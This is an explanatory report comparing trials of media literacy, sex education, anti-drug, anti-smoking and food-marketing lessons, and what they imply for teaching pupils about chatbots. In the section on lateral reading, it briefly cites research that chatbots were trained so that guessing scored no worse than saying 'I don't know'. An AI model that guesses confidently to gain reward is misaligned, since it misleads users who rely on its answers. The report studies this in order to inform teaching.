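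Practice on live websites was impossible in most of Bihar, where only 19% of the pupils used the internet. Teachers used discussion and printed sheets instead, and pupils still became better at judging claims. Whether pupils need live material probably depends on the aim of the lesson. They can learn from paper how stories use emotional language to mislead, but they can hardly develop the habit of opening a new tab if they have no browser to practise on.

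Amar and colleagues also credit the authority of teachers and of the government agency that endorsed the course. More than a quarter of the parents who would enrol their children again mentioned their trust in the agency. Other evidence suggests that a live teacher is not always necessary. Jeong and colleagues found no difference according to who delivered a programme, and in *Lateral reading* (2021), college students learned the routine from online modules in their own time. College students may be better at studying alone than 14-year-olds, though. Schoenberger reports that the Bihar team plans to compare two ways of teaching media literacy in Brazilian public schools.

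Pupils must also want to use what they have learned. In the reanalysis of 30 experiments, paying people for correct answers helped them tell true from false without making them more suspicious. Media literacy training did not do this. Some people evidently judge badly because they do not try, and more instruction will not help them much. The Bihar pupils had volunteered and were working towards a certificate, so they may have tried harder than a typical class. The Nebraska pupils had not volunteered, so their gains are a better guide to what an ordinary school could expect.

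Students' willingness to use what a lesson teaches can also depend on whether they trust the source it recommends. In *Influence of Political Orientation on Civic Online Reasoning Strategies*, a study of 364 college students, liberal and unaffiliated students used Wikipedia more after a course in lateral reading, but conservative students did not.

### Lateral reading with a chatbot

None of these trials taught pupils to check a chatbot's answers. The Canadian course divides lateral reading into three steps: investigating the source, checking the claim elsewhere and tracing information to its original context. The first step is much less useful with a chatbot, and the other two still help but take more work.

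A pupil who learns that food companies fund a website has a reason to doubt what it publishes about sugar. But learning that OpenAI makes ChatGPT does not help her decide which of two ChatGPT answers is wrong, because both came from the same company. An answer's tone is also a poor guide to whether it is correct. Wineburg and Ziv (2025), in *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words That Are Essential*, cite OpenAI research showing that chatbots in training scored no better for answering "I don't know" than for giving a wrong answer, so guessing could raise their score but not lower it.

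Pupils can still check a chatbot's claims against other sources, but one search covers less than it does for a website. If a pupil finds that a respected hospital runs a website, she has some reason to trust every page on it. A chatbot's answer may contain nine true statements and one false one, all in the same confident style. If she checks three of the ten at random, she has a 30% chance of finding the false one, and if all three turn out to be true, she may trust the rest more than she should. She would do better to check the statements that matter most to her essay or decision.

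Tracing information to its origin is the skill that transfers best to chatbots, if the chatbot cites its sources. A pupil can open a cited page, find out who published it and see whether it supports the chatbot's sentence. This would expose the invented studies that Charleston's course warns about, and real studies that the chatbot has misreported. If the answer has no citations, she can ask for some, but she then has to check that they exist.

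A pupil who checks a chatbot's answer also has to know when she has reached a different source. Sara Baldassar, who teaches grades 6 to 8 in Cleveland, Ohio, told JMIR, a publisher of health research, that some of her students do not realise that the results at the top of a Google search are AI-generated. A pupil could compare a chatbot's answer with one of these AI summaries and believe she had consulted two independent sources. A lesson on lateral reading now has to teach pupils to scroll past the summary or open the pages it cites.

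If a chatbot is nearly always right, most checks will confirm its answers, and pupils may come to see checking as a waste of time. Teachers would then have to get pupils who have rarely caught a mistake to keep checking the answers that matter.

Learning to investigate sources may help pupils more with emotional reliance on chatbots and disclosure to them than with judging accuracy. In *Civil Beat's Fact Checking 101 (2025)*, the Nebraska team describes teaching students to ask which organisation is behind a claim and whether it has a conflict of interest. A pupil could ask the same questions about a companion chatbot and find out who stores her conversations and whether the company earns more when she keeps talking. The Nebraska and Bihar researchers measured how pupils judged information, so their trials cannot show whether knowing this would lead her to disclose less or log off sooner.

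## Sex education and changes in sexual risk-taking

Sex education has the longest record of any teaching that researchers judge by what pupils later do in private. Besides asking pupils about their behaviour, some researchers have tested their blood or searched medical records for up to seven years after the lessons. Many programmes taught pupils something, but few clearly changed their behaviour. One of the exceptions was a 40-minute class visit in Kenya, which reduced teenage childbearing by more than a quarter. Training teachers there in the official curriculum had no detectable effect on it.

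### The main approaches

Abstinence-until-marriage programmes teach pupils to wait until marriage to have sex, and do not cover safer sex. Comprehensive risk reduction programmes may also recommend waiting, but they explain condoms and contraception for pupils who do not wait. A narrower approach gives pupils specific information about risk, such as which partners are most likely to have HIV. Other programmes add lessons about gender and power, such as whether a girl feels able to refuse sex with a boyfriend who won't use a condom.

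The choice between these approaches depends partly on what teenagers are willing to change. *Do Teenagers Respond to HIV Risk Information* (Dupas 2009) distinguishes between whether people have sex and what kind of sex they have, and with whom. If pupils would abstain when the only alternative they know about is dangerous sex, a school has a reason to leave out the safer options. But if they are more willing to change how they have sex than whether they have it, leaving out those options withholds information they would use. A course on chatbots involves a similar choice between urging pupils to avoid them and teaching pupils to use them carefully.

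### Abstinence programmes in the United States

From 1998 the US government spent $50 million a year on abstinence education, and states had to add three dollars for every four federal dollars. Funded programmes had to teach that sex outside marriage is likely to cause psychological and physical harm. Congress also ordered an evaluation, which the research firm Mathematica carried out for the Department of Health and Human Services. Its report, *Impacts of Four Title V, Section 510 Abstinence Education Programs*, describes randomised trials in Virginia, Florida, Wisconsin and Mississippi. The researchers surveyed 2,057 young people four to six years after they joined the study, when they were about 16 and a half on average.

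In both the programme group and the comparison group, 49% said they had never had sex, and those who had were 14.9 years old on average the first time. The groups reported the same rates of unprotected sex and nearly the same numbers of partners. With a sample of this size, the programmes are unlikely to have raised the share who abstained by more than four or five percentage points, although one of the four programmes might have done somewhat better than the others.

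The programmes changed pupils' knowledge slightly. Asked which of 13 diseases were sexually transmitted (nine were), the programme group classified 69% correctly and the comparison group 67%. The programme group did better on both kinds of disease, so they had not simply learned to call every disease sexually transmitted. But they were also more likely to say, wrongly, that condoms *never* prevent HIV (21% compared with 17%). They had become more suspicious of something that protects them, much as the Estonian pupils rejected more of ChatGPT's correct answers.

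Too little teaching cannot explain why the four programmes failed, since all of them offered more than 50 hours, about ten times as much as the media literacy courses in Nebraska and Bihar. One met for two and a half hours after school every day. The timing may have been a bigger problem, because most pupils finished before high school, when many teenagers start having sex. Nearly all pupils also began with friends who supported abstinence, but four years later the typical pupil said that only two of their five closest friends did.

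One abstinence programme delayed sex, by pupils' own account. John Jemmott and colleagues recruited sixth- and seventh-grade volunteers from four schools in low-income African American communities. According to the What Works Clearinghouse's *WWC Quick Review of the Report "Efficacy of a Theory-Based Abstinence-Only Intervention"* (2010), the researchers randomly assigned 134 pupils to the programme, which took eight hours over two Saturdays, and 134 to lessons on other health topics. Among pupils who had not had sex before, 34% of the abstinence group said two years later that they had since had sex, compared with 49% of the health group. The groups did not differ significantly in unprotected sex or in having several partners.

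Unlike the programmes that Congress funded, this one encouraged pupils to wait until they were better prepared for the consequences of sex, rather than until they married. It taught them to resist pressure and did not portray sex as bad or condoms as useless. The Guttmacher Institute's *Review of New Study on a Theory-Based Abstinence Program* calls it the first abstinence-only programme to delay sex in a randomised trial.

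The trial also tested other lessons of the same length, and *Abstinence-Only Education and Teen Pregnancy Rates* gives the counts. After two years, 64 of 95 pupils (67%) in the abstinence group had still not had sex, compared with 59% of pupils whose lessons combined abstinence with safer sex, 53% of those who had the health lessons, and 48% of those who learned only about safer sex. The gap between the abstinence and combined lessons could easily be due to chance. Even the 14-point gap between the abstinence and health lessons is uncertain, since these counts are consistent with a true difference of anywhere from about zero to 28 points.

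The two evaluations cannot confirm that pupils will accept advice to wait but not advice to wait for marriage, because they also differed in their pupils, lessons and follow-up. Jemmott's pupils had volunteered, and the researchers last surveyed them after two years rather than four to six, so the effect may have faded later. The trial also did not show fewer infections or pregnancies. The US National Institute of Mental Health's *Teaching Teens About Abstinence May Delay Sexual Activity, Reduce Risk Behaviors* lists these among the questions for further research.

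### Telling girls which partners carry the most risk

Dupas's experiment in 328 primary schools in western Kenya compared an abstinence message with specific information. In a random half of the schools, three teachers per school attended training in the national HIV curriculum. The official textbook told pupils to "Avoid Sex" and to say no to sex before marriage. It did not mention condoms or relationships between girls and older men.

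In 2004, a project officer from an aid organisation visited 71 of the schools, which Dupas chose at random from those with and without trained teachers. The officer spent 40 minutes with Grade 8 pupils, whose average age was 15. They watched a ten-minute cartoon in which a shopkeeper offers a girl school fees and presents to trap her into sex, and then discussed such relationships. The officer wrote on the blackboard the HIV rates in a nearby city the pupils knew well. The rate was 4% among boys aged 15 to 19, 13% among men aged 20 to 24, 28% among men aged 25 to 29, and 32% among men in their thirties. Before the visit, only 29% of girls had known that older men were more likely than teenage boys to have HIV.

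| Measure | Source of the data | Difference after the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Girls who started childbearing within a year | Former schoolmates | Down 1.5 points, from 5.4% |
| Pregnancies by men more than five years older | Home visits | Down 62% |
| Pregnancies by partners closer in age | Home visits | About the same |
| Girls who had ever had sex | Questionnaire | Up 10 points |
| Boys who had ever had sex | Questionnaire | Up 12.5 points |
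| Girls who used a condom the last time | Questionnaire | Up 11 points, from 36% |

The visit seems to have led girls to avoid older men, and some girls chose boys their own age and used condoms, though it would have looked like a failure if judged by how many pupils said they had had sex. The questionnaire results are less reliable than the others because they cover only pupils who went on to secondary school, who tended to be richer and have better marks. The aid organisation that made the visits also ran the survey, so pupils who recognised it may simply have been more honest about having sex.

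Trained teachers were 50% more likely to have mentioned HIV in the previous week, and two years later their pupils scored higher on tests about it. Yet girls in these schools were just as likely to have children as girls elsewhere. A school system that measured only teaching and test scores would have kept the training and might never have tried the visit. The visit cost only $98 for each pregnancy averted, according to J-PAL, a research network that summarises trials of anti-poverty programmes.

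HIV infection was too rare among the pupils for Dupas to measure an effect on it, so she used childbearing as a proxy for unprotected sex. This proxy misses any pregnancies that ended in abortion and any sex that carries a risk of HIV but not of pregnancy. There are also hints that older men whom the Grade 8 girls turned down instead approached Grade 7 girls, who had not heard the information.

It is also unclear which part of the visit worked. Dupas argues that general alarm about HIV could not explain why girls moved from older partners to younger ones, so they must have learned that some partners are riskier than others. This is convincing, but the cartoon also portrayed older men as dangerous, and the girls may have remembered its shopkeeper better than the percentages.

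The visit gave pupils information that was new to most of them and that they could act on without giving up relationships altogether. This is its most useful feature for AI literacy, and many lessons about chatbots lack it because they warn of errors and data collection, which many pupils probably know about already.

### A doll that was meant to discourage pregnancy

Giving girls experience of caring for a simulated baby did not reduce teenage pregnancy in Western Australia. Schools there gave girls aged 13 to 15 a doll that imitated the feeding and sleeping patterns of a six-week-old baby, hoping that the broken nights would put them off early motherhood. Each girl looked after the doll for 64 hours (*An infant simulator programme did not reduce teenage pregnancy*, 2016).

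In *Efficacy of infant simulator programmes to prevent teenage pregnancy*, Brinkman, Johnson and colleagues randomly assigned 57 schools in Perth to either a programme in which girls cared for a simulator doll or ordinary health lessons. They followed 2,834 girls through hospital and abortion clinic records until the age of 20. In the schools with dolls, 8% of the girls had at least one baby, compared with 4% in the other schools, and 9% ended their first pregnancy by abortion, compared with 6%. After the researchers adjusted for other differences between the girls, those who had cared for a doll were 36% more likely to become pregnant, though the true increase could plausibly be between 10% and 67%.

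Everyone involved knew which schools had the dolls. This could have biased girls' answers to a questionnaire, but it probably didn't bias the hospital records of births. Nobody knows why the programme backfired. *Use of infant simulators does not reduce teenage pregnancies* (Barclay, 2016) reports two guesses from earlier research: some girls may have thought a real baby would be easier than the doll, and others may have enjoyed the attention they received while looking after it.

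If a teacher had asked the girls at the end of the 64 hours whether the doll was exhausting, they might well have said yes, and the teacher might have concluded that the programme worked. A school could make the same mistake with companion chatbots. If pupils spend a weekend with one to learn how shallow it is, some may end up liking it, and the teacher may not find out.

### When researchers count infections and pregnancies

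Reviews that rely mainly on what pupils report are more encouraging than these trials. The largest was by Chin and colleagues (2012) for the Community Guide, a collection of American reviews of public health programmes. According to *A synthesis of meta-analytic evidence of behavioral interventions to reduce HIV/STIs*, its part on comprehensive programmes included 48 results on condom use and 29 on unprotected sex, but only eight on sexually transmitted infections. Fonner, Armstrong and colleagues (2014), in *School Based Sex Education and HIV Prevention in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, pooled results on five outcomes, including knowledge, age at first sex and condom use, but none was a count of infections or pregnancies. Both reviews judged the programmes effective.

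*School-based interventions for preventing HIV, sexually transmitted infections, and pregnancy in adolescents* (Mason-Jones and colleagues, 2016) is a review of eight trials with 55,157 participants in Africa, Europe and Chile. It was produced for Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, and included only randomised trials that measured outcomes objectively, such as through blood tests or medical records. The table shows the results for the educational programmes. A relative risk of 1 means the outcome was equally common among pupils who had the lessons and those who did not.

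| Outcome | Measured by | Relative risk | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pregnancy at the end of the trial | Urine tests, or school reports and home visits | 0.99 | 0.85 to 1.16 |
| Genital herpes | Blood tests | 1.04 | 0.94 to 1.15 |
| HIV | Blood tests | 1.03 | 0.80 to 1.32 |
| First sex during the trial | Pupils' reports | 0.96 | 0.91 to 1.01 |
| Condom use the last time | Pupils' reports | 1.00 | 0.97 to 1.03 |

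The trials were too small to show whether the lessons reduced HIV. Only about 1% of pupils had it, so a trial would need more than 43,000 participants to reliably detect a 25% reduction. Detecting the same reduction would take about 4,500 participants for pregnancy and 3,600 for herpes, and the review had more than enough for both. The lessons might still have prevented up to 15% of pregnancies, but not many more.

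In a Chilean trial, girls who took a course on abstinence and fertility had about 80% fewer pregnancies over the following years. Longer-term pregnancies were 45% lower across four trials including this one, but 7% lower without it, and the smaller reduction could be due to chance. Mason-Jones and colleagues had good reasons to distrust the Chilean figure. The trial's researchers had assigned alternate classes to the course, asked for consent only from the parents of girls who took it, and relied on school records in a country where abortion was illegal.

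When pupils report their own behaviour, an ineffective course can look effective if it teaches them which answers adults want. Suppose 40% of pupils in both the taught and untaught groups have had unprotected sex. If one in ten of these pupils hides it in the untaught group and one in four hides it in the taught group, the reported rates will be 36% and 30%. The course will seem to have reduced unprotected sex by a sixth when it changed nobody's behaviour. Concealment on this scale is plausible. Dupas cites a study in western Kenya in which 12% of women who said they were virgins had HIV, and most of them had other sexually transmitted infections too. In Dupas's own survey, 75 girls and 25 boys said they had never had sex, but later in the same questionnaire said they had a regular sexual partner.

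Concealment cannot explain all of the contrast between the reviews, because pupils' own reports did not improve either in the trials that Mason-Jones and colleagues reviewed (see the last two rows of the table). Much of the contrast must therefore come from the studies each review included. Researchers who test the blood of thousands of pupils also tend to run larger and more careful trials, while many earlier studies did not assign pupils at random. For example, a 2010 review of 28 experimental studies of programmes for young people in sub-Saharan Africa found that only 11 were randomised trials.

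Researchers have also repeated promising programmes without getting the same results. *Be Proud! Be Responsible!*, an American course, looked effective in an early trial. *Systematic Review of Abstinence-Plus HIV Prevention Programs in High-Income Countries* mentions a later trial in ten suburban high schools, whose preliminary results showed no significant effect on behaviour after a year. From 2010 the US government's Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program paid for new trials of courses with good earlier results, and many of those trials also found no effect. The first trial of a course often has its inventors on hand and teachers who believe in it, which later trials may lack.

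Two trials in the Cochrane review gave girls money or free school uniforms to help them stay in school, instead of teaching them about sex. Pregnancies fell by about a quarter, though the true fall could be as small as 1%. Some of what looks like poor judgement may be a response to poverty, which lessons can't remove. Similarly, a lonely pupil who talks to a chatbot every night may need company more than information about chatbots.

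### What effective programmes have in common

Douglas Kirby, an American researcher who reviewed sex education for decades, tried to work out why some programmes succeed. According to Dupas, Kirby's 2008 review of 56 American studies found that most abstinence programmes did not delay sex, while two-thirds of the comprehensive ones seemed to change behaviour. Kirby and his colleagues compared programmes and identified 17 characteristics of effective ones.

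The designers of an effective sex education curriculum find out what pupils need, identify which behaviours lead to harm and what influences those behaviours, and test the lessons on a small group first. The curriculum has a clear health goal, concentrates on a few specific behaviours, gives an unambiguous message about them, and discusses the situations in which they arise. It addresses attitudes, perceived norms and confidence as well as knowledge, and has pupils take part in activities relevant to their own lives. Delivering it well includes securing the support of the authorities, training the teachers and teaching nearly all of the planned activities.

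This advice is sensible, but it is based on the characteristics successful programmes shared, and unsuccessful ones may have had many of them too. Mason-Jones and colleagues note that the programmes in their review had many of the recommended characteristics and still failed to reduce infections or pregnancies. To show that a characteristic matters, researchers would have to randomly assign pupils to versions of a course with and without it.

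The evidence for teaching about gender and power has the same limitation. *The case for addressing gender and power in sexuality and HIV education* (Haberland, 2015) compared 22 rigorously evaluated programmes. Eight of the ten that addressed gender or power were associated with fewer infections or unintended pregnancies, compared with two of the twelve that did not. The difference is too large to dismiss as chance. But nobody assigned the topic to programmes at random, and designers who included it may also have made better programmes in other ways. Four of the educational programmes in the Cochrane review also covered gender roles, and none clearly reduced pregnancies or infections. They may have covered the topic too briefly, since Mason-Jones and colleagues could not tell how far they had discussed exploitation or violence.

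Researchers have used random assignment to test a few other features. *Adolescent Abstinence and Unprotected Sex in CyberSenga, an Internet-Based HIV Prevention Program* describes a trial with 366 adolescents in which half of those who took the online course also received a booster. Six months later, the share who had not had sex in the past three months was 77% among those who received the booster, 74% among those who took only the course, and 75% among those who took neither, differences that could easily be due to chance.

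| Feature of the programme | Evidence | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Specific information about the riskiest choices | Fewer births after the Kenyan visits, but not after training in the curriculum (Dupas) | Randomised, but the programmes also differed in length, teacher and use of film |
| Abstinence message or combined message | No clear difference over two years (Jemmott's trial) | Randomised, with equal teaching time |
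| Booster | No clear benefit (CyberSenga) | Randomised, small groups |
| Lessons on gender and power | Much higher success rate (Haberland) | Comparison across programmes |
| Length, setting, teaching by other pupils | No significant differences (Chin and colleagues) | Comparison across programmes |
| Preparation, participation and trained teachers | Common among successful programmes (Kirby) | Comparison across programmes |

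The row on length conflicts with the results for media literacy, where programmes with more sessions had larger effects. Those effects were mostly on judgement and knowledge, which pupils can improve by practising in class. Sexual behaviour happens outside class and much later, so extra hours may matter less than whether pupils remember something useful when they need it. Specific information is the feature in the table with the best support from an experiment on real behaviour, though only from one country.

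### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

Like sex, chatbot use mostly happens where teachers can't see it, and pupils enjoy it or find it useful. It can also be good for them, so a course cannot simply aim to minimize it. Most American teenagers already use chatbots, and many schools expect them to. The Kenyan distinction between *whether* and *how* therefore applies well here. Pupils may be more willing to leave a friend's name out of a question, or to check a medical answer, than to stop asking chatbots questions. Hossain's survey of undergraduates was consistent with this.

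Pupils may misreport their chatbot use, just as they may misreport their sexual behaviour, and over-reliance leaves no official record comparable to a birth record. But researchers can observe pupils' chatbot use much more easily than their behaviour in relationships.

The comparison is weaker where sex education teaches pupils to deal with another person. Comprehensive courses spend much of their time on how to refuse a partner or persuade one to use a condom, and lessons on gender and power cover who gets to decide. A pupil can close a chatbot without anyone's agreement. But if pupils learn to log off earlier, the company can respond by making the chatbot more entertaining, much as Dupas expected that older men might respond to girls' caution by offering them more money.

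Teenagers also make decisions about chatbots far more often than decisions about sex. They may make dozens of small decisions about a chatbot in a week, compared with a handful of important ones about sex in a year. Although a single warning may be enough to change a rare decision, changing a daily habit probably takes practice. The frequency of chatbot use does help researchers, because a trial could record many decisions per pupil. It might therefore need fewer pupils than a pregnancy trial, which gets one yes-or-no result per girl after months or years.

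Chatbots change much faster than the risks of sex. In 2004, the project officers showed Kenyan pupils HIV rates published in 1997, which were still a good enough guide to which partners to avoid. A list of questions that chatbots get wrong would be out of date within a year or two. Giving pupils specific information about risk is the most promising approach in sex education, but for chatbots, teachers would have to keep replacing that information or have pupils find out for themselves where the current version fails.

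## Frightening teenagers versus appealing to their independence

If pupils already know the main risks of chatbots, a lesson has to make them want to act on that knowledge. Adults have often tried to do this by frightening teenagers or having an authority figure warn them. A newer approach presents the safer choice as a way of standing up to companies that manipulate young people. Researchers have tested both approaches, but on drugs, crime, smoking and food rather than chatbot use.

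### Police officers and prison visits

DARE (Drug Abuse Resistance Education) began in Los Angeles in 1983 and became the largest school drug programme in the United States. A police officer usually taught 17 weekly lessons of 45 to 60 minutes, which covered the facts about drugs and how to resist pressure from friends. By 2007, 26 million American children had taken part.

*A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review* (Pan and Bai, 2009) combined 20 studies of DARE. The average effect on the use of tobacco, alcohol and other drugs was *d* = 0.05, so the average pupil who took DARE did better than about 52% of those who didn't. This figure is probably too high, because it gives every study equal weight and by far the largest effect came from a study with only 28 pupils in its comparison group. Without that study, the average is 0.03. *Project D.A.R.E. outcome effectiveness revisited*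 (West and O'Neal, 2016, first published in 2004) put the effect at 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.08. Too little teaching is unlikely to explain these small effects, since DARE lasted at least twice as long as the media literacy courses in Nebraska and Bihar.

DARE had a slightly larger effect (0.10) on a mixed group of outcomes that included self-esteem, resistance to peer pressure, and attitudes to drugs and to the police. But this effect averaged 0.23 in the four studies that surveyed pupils right after the lessons, and 0.01 in the five that waited three years or more. Parents and teachers liked the programme, and a school that surveyed its pupils as soon as it ended would have seen good results.

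DARE is an imperfect test of fear because officers spent much of their time on facts and social skills. The results show that a long course of warnings from an authority figure did very little, but they do not show what happens when adults set out to scare teenagers. The curricula in these studies also date from 1985 to 1999, and officers have since moved from lecturing towards leading discussions.

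Scared Straight is a better test of that. In this and similar American programmes, teenagers who had broken the law, or seemed likely to, visited a prison and met inmates, which was meant to deter them from crime. The Cochrane review *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) covers nine trials with 946 participants, almost all male, with an average age of 15 to 17. Seven trials had usable official records of later offences, and in these the visits raised the odds of offending by 68%. If 30 out of every 100 teenagers in the comparison group went on to offend, about 42 out of every 100 who visited a prison would, though the true number could plausibly be from 34 to 50.

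The result held when Petrosino and colleagues left out the trial with the weakest random assignment and the one that lost the most participants. Nobody knows why the visits backfired, and MMU PERU's *Scared Straight programmes*, a summary by a research unit at Manchester Metropolitan University, lists this as a gap in the evidence. Some boys may have admired the inmates or wanted to prove that they weren't afraid. Others may have made friends with more experienced offenders on the trip. If those friendships were the cause, the lesson for schools would be about grouping troubled teenagers together and would have little to do with fear. The trials also took place between 1967 and 1992 and did not involve ordinary classes, so a frightening lesson about chatbots might not do the same damage.

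Nor do these programmes prove that warnings always fail. The successful class visits in Kenya were warnings too.

### The "truth" campaign

In the late 1990s, an American advertising campaign called "truth" attacked tobacco companies for hiding the harm that cigarettes do. Until then, teenagers who wanted to defy adults could smoke. Christopher Bryan, a psychologist who later adapted the campaign's approach for food, said in The Counter's *Teen rebels reject junk food* that the campaign was the first to frame *not* smoking as the rebellious choice.

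Smoking among American pupils in grades 8, 10 and 12 fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. Researchers estimated how much of this fall was due to the campaign by comparing places where its advertising was heavier or lighter, allowing for differences in tobacco taxes and state spending on tobacco control. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates programmes, they concluded that smoking would have fallen only to 19.6% without the campaign, a difference of roughly 300,000 young smokers. Farrelly, Nonnemaker and colleagues (2009), in *The influence of the national truth® campaign on smoking initiation*, also found that young people exposed to more of the advertising were less likely to start smoking.

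These are large benefits for public health, but the evidence is weaker than a randomised trial would provide, because places with more of the advertising may have differed in ways that the researchers did not measure. Truth Initiative's *truth® campaign successful in saving lives and preventing youth smoking* (2017) estimates that the campaign kept more than 300,000 young people from smoking in 2015 and 2016. Truth Initiative runs the campaign, and its estimate depends on how young people regard the "truth" brand. Those who already dislike smoking may think better of an anti-smoking brand. Neither estimate can show how much of the effect came from the appeal to rebellion and how much would have come from years of national advertising on any theme.

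### An exposé of the food industry

Bryan, David Yeager and colleagues turned the same idea into a school lesson and tested it in randomised trials with eighth-graders (aged about 13 or 14) in Texas. Pupils read an article, based on real reporting, about how food companies design snacks to be addictive, put deceptive claims on labels, and aim their advertising at young children and the poor. According to Scientific American, the material portrayed the executives as middle-aged men in suits who would not want to eat their own products. Pupils also read comments from older teenagers who were angry about these practices, and then wrote about how they would fight back.

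Showing pupils how advertisers manipulate them resembles inoculation, but this lesson also tries to make resistance attractive. A conventional health lesson asks teenagers to obey adults now for the sake of their health in middle age. *Wanting to matter and learning to care*, a review of research on adolescent development, describes an alternative that presents healthy eaters as independent thinkers who stand up to the food industry. A pupil who drinks water at lunch can then feel that she has made her own decision and gained some respect, without waiting 30 years for the benefit.

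In the first trial, the comparison group read ordinary material about healthy eating. The next day, all the pupils chose snacks and drinks. For the second trial, the researchers added an activity called "Make It True", in which pupils drew or wrote on food advertisements to make them honest. On a picture of the rapper Drake promoting Sprite, one pupil wrote, "He's doing it for money." The school gave the researchers a complete log of each pupil's cafeteria purchases, so the results did not depend on what pupils said they ate.

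| Trial | Teaching | Measure | Result compared with health education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, published 2016 | Exposé and writing | Snacks and drinks chosen the next day | 11 points more swapped an unhealthy snack for a healthier one; 7 points more chose water |
| Texas, published 2019, boys | Exposé and "Make It True", two sessions | Cafeteria purchases over three months | 31% fewer unhealthy snacks and drinks |
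| Texas, published 2019, girls | The same | The same | No clear difference |
| Spain, published 2025 | All the activities in one 50-minute session | Pupils' own reports | No change in unhealthy food; more healthy food after a week but not after three months |

Chicago Booth's *Broccoli v. French fries* (2016) reports the first trial, and Chicago Booth's *New study finds simple way to inoculate teens against junk food marketing* reports the second. The effect on boys was remarkable for less than two hours of teaching. It lasted at least until the end of the school year, when measurements stopped. By contrast, the game Bad News had no clear effect after a month, even on ratings of false posts.

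The girls' result is harder to interpret. The exposé made girls, like boys, react more negatively to junk food, but girls in both groups bought similar things, which could mean that both lessons worked on girls or that neither did. The researchers suspect that the health lesson influenced girls because it mentioned calories, which may have triggered pressure to be thin. Science News Explores' *Youthful rebellion leads some teens to eat better* reports that girls in both groups bought slightly less unhealthy food than before, while boys who had the health lesson did not change. If something else, such as a new menu, had caused the girls' decline, it would probably have affected those boys too. Both lessons therefore seem to have helped girls a little, but confirming this would have required a third group with no lesson.

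The 2019 trial also had only 362 pupils, all at one school, so the main result probably comes from about 90 boys in each group. The cafeteria log could not include crisps that boys brought from home or bought on the way back. Besides appealing to independence, the exposé gave pupils new facts, comments from older teenagers and a more entertaining task than the comparison group had. Any of these differences could have helped, and a dull exposé might have had no effect.

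### A shorter version in Spain

*Effects of a Values Alignment Intervention on the Improvement of Eating Habits* (2025) reports a trial in the Basque province of Bizkaia, the first attempt by another team to repeat the result with adolescents. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes, with 592 pupils aged 12 to 16 in total, to the exposé or a health lesson. Pupils who had the exposé did not cut down on unhealthy food. A week later, they reported eating roughly a fifth of a serving more fruit and vegetables a day, relative to the comparison group, but this gain had disappeared by three months.

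The trial does not refute the one in Texas. It condensed about 100 minutes of teaching into 50, and the researchers suspect that a second session would have made the effect last. They also relied on pupils to remember how many snacks and soft drinks they had each day, which is much less precise than a cafeteria log. The main analysis did not look at boys separately, so it could have missed an effect limited to them. But so far the lesson has worked only at full length, in one American school, and with half of the pupils, which is not enough evidence to justify a ministry of education buying it.

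The Spanish pupils most often said they ate junk food because it tasted better. They also mentioned eating with friends, and some felt that certain foods were addictive. Anger at a company may help pupils when they choose what to eat, but it doesn't make the alternative taste better, and their habits can last longer than the anger.

### From snacks to chatbots

If an exposé about chatbot companies works by making pupils angry, it may lead them to reject right and wrong answers alike, as the Estonian text seems to have done. The food trials did not have this problem because refusing a biscuit costs pupils nothing important, whereas they lose something by rejecting a correct explanation of photosynthesis. An exposé is therefore a poor way to teach pupils to check schoolwork.

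Appealing to independence suits lessons on emotional reliance and disclosure better, because the company's interests may really conflict with the pupil's. A company that earns more when users keep talking has a reason to build a companion that is hard to leave. Pupils who resent being manipulated could act on that by logging off or keeping a secret to themselves, without having to distrust everything a chatbot tells them. Lonely pupils might still find this hard, for much the same reason the Spanish pupils gave about taste.

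It also matters whom pupils see as trying to control them. The lesson about cafeteria food could present food companies as the controlling adults. In a school that restricts chatbots, the adult pupils would most obviously defy is the teacher, and using a chatbot may already be an act of rebellion. A teacher who presents an exposé and then announces a ban could easily undo the exposé's effect. The exposé would also have to be accurate, because pupils who caught the teacher exaggerating would have good reason to feel manipulated by the lesson.

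### When lessons for everyone do harm

Schools usually teach whole classes, including many pupils who don't have the problem a lesson addresses. These lessons can do harm even when they aren't meant to frighten anyone. WISE Teens, for example, taught young adolescents skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment that helps people manage intense emotions. Straight after the course, participants reported more symptoms of depression (*d* = 0.22) and anxiety (*d* = 0.28) than the comparison group.

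Most of the differences had faded by the follow-up, but participants still reported slightly worse relationships with their mothers (*d* = 0.16) and fathers (*d* = 0.17). Those who practised the skills more at home generally did better, though they may have practised more because the skills were already helping them. The evaluators advised against giving the course to all young adolescents in its current form.

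Part of the increase in symptoms may have come from pupils learning to notice or name feelings they already had. That would be less worrying, but it would not easily explain why they got on worse with their parents.

A lesson on emotional reliance carries a similar risk. Probably no more than a third of young people have asked a chatbot for emotional support, so most of a class would hear about a habit they do not have. Suppose 20 pupils in a year group of 100 regularly turn to a chatbot for comfort. If a lesson leads five of them to stop but makes five of the other 80 curious enough to start, the total stays at 20. A trial that reported only the average would show no effect and hide both the benefit and the harm.

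### A lesson on agency in China

In *Cultivating Agency in the AI Era*, Zeyang Chen and colleagues (2026) registered a trial of appealing to pupils' independence in a lesson about AI itself. They planned to include about 3,000 pupils in grades 7 and 8, in roughly 60 classes at three or four Chinese schools. Half the classes, chosen at random, would have a 45-minute lesson from their regular teacher, who would follow a script and record the session. The other half would have no lesson on AI.

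The lesson aims to turn pupils from passive users of AI into active ones who decide what they want from it. Unlike the food exposé, it has no villain. Pupils discuss what AI can and cannot do, consider human strengths such as creativity and empathy, and practise working with AI for a purpose of their own. The researchers chose this approach partly because technical skills may soon go out of date.

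The planned tests measure behaviour more directly than those in most studies of AI literacy. Pupils judge AI-generated content, and the researchers record whether they check the facts. Other tasks measure whether pupils look for reasons when AI gives them a direct answer, how creative they are when they can see AI's ideas, and how well they describe a situation to a chatbot. Pupils earn tokens for school supplies, but for each question only one pupil per class, drawn by lottery, receives the reward. They take the tests within 48 hours of the lesson and again three months later.

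The researchers registered the trial on 15 March, about a week before the first lessons, whereas Xiong registered the Chongqing trial after it had finished. But the entry seems rushed. One part lists 60 classes and another lists 50, and the second labels the lesson an "anti-fraud module", which looks like text left over from a different project. The entry includes no estimate of the smallest effect the trial could detect. It also does not specify how much of the AI-generated content will be accurate, so pupils who doubt everything might score well on fact-checking.

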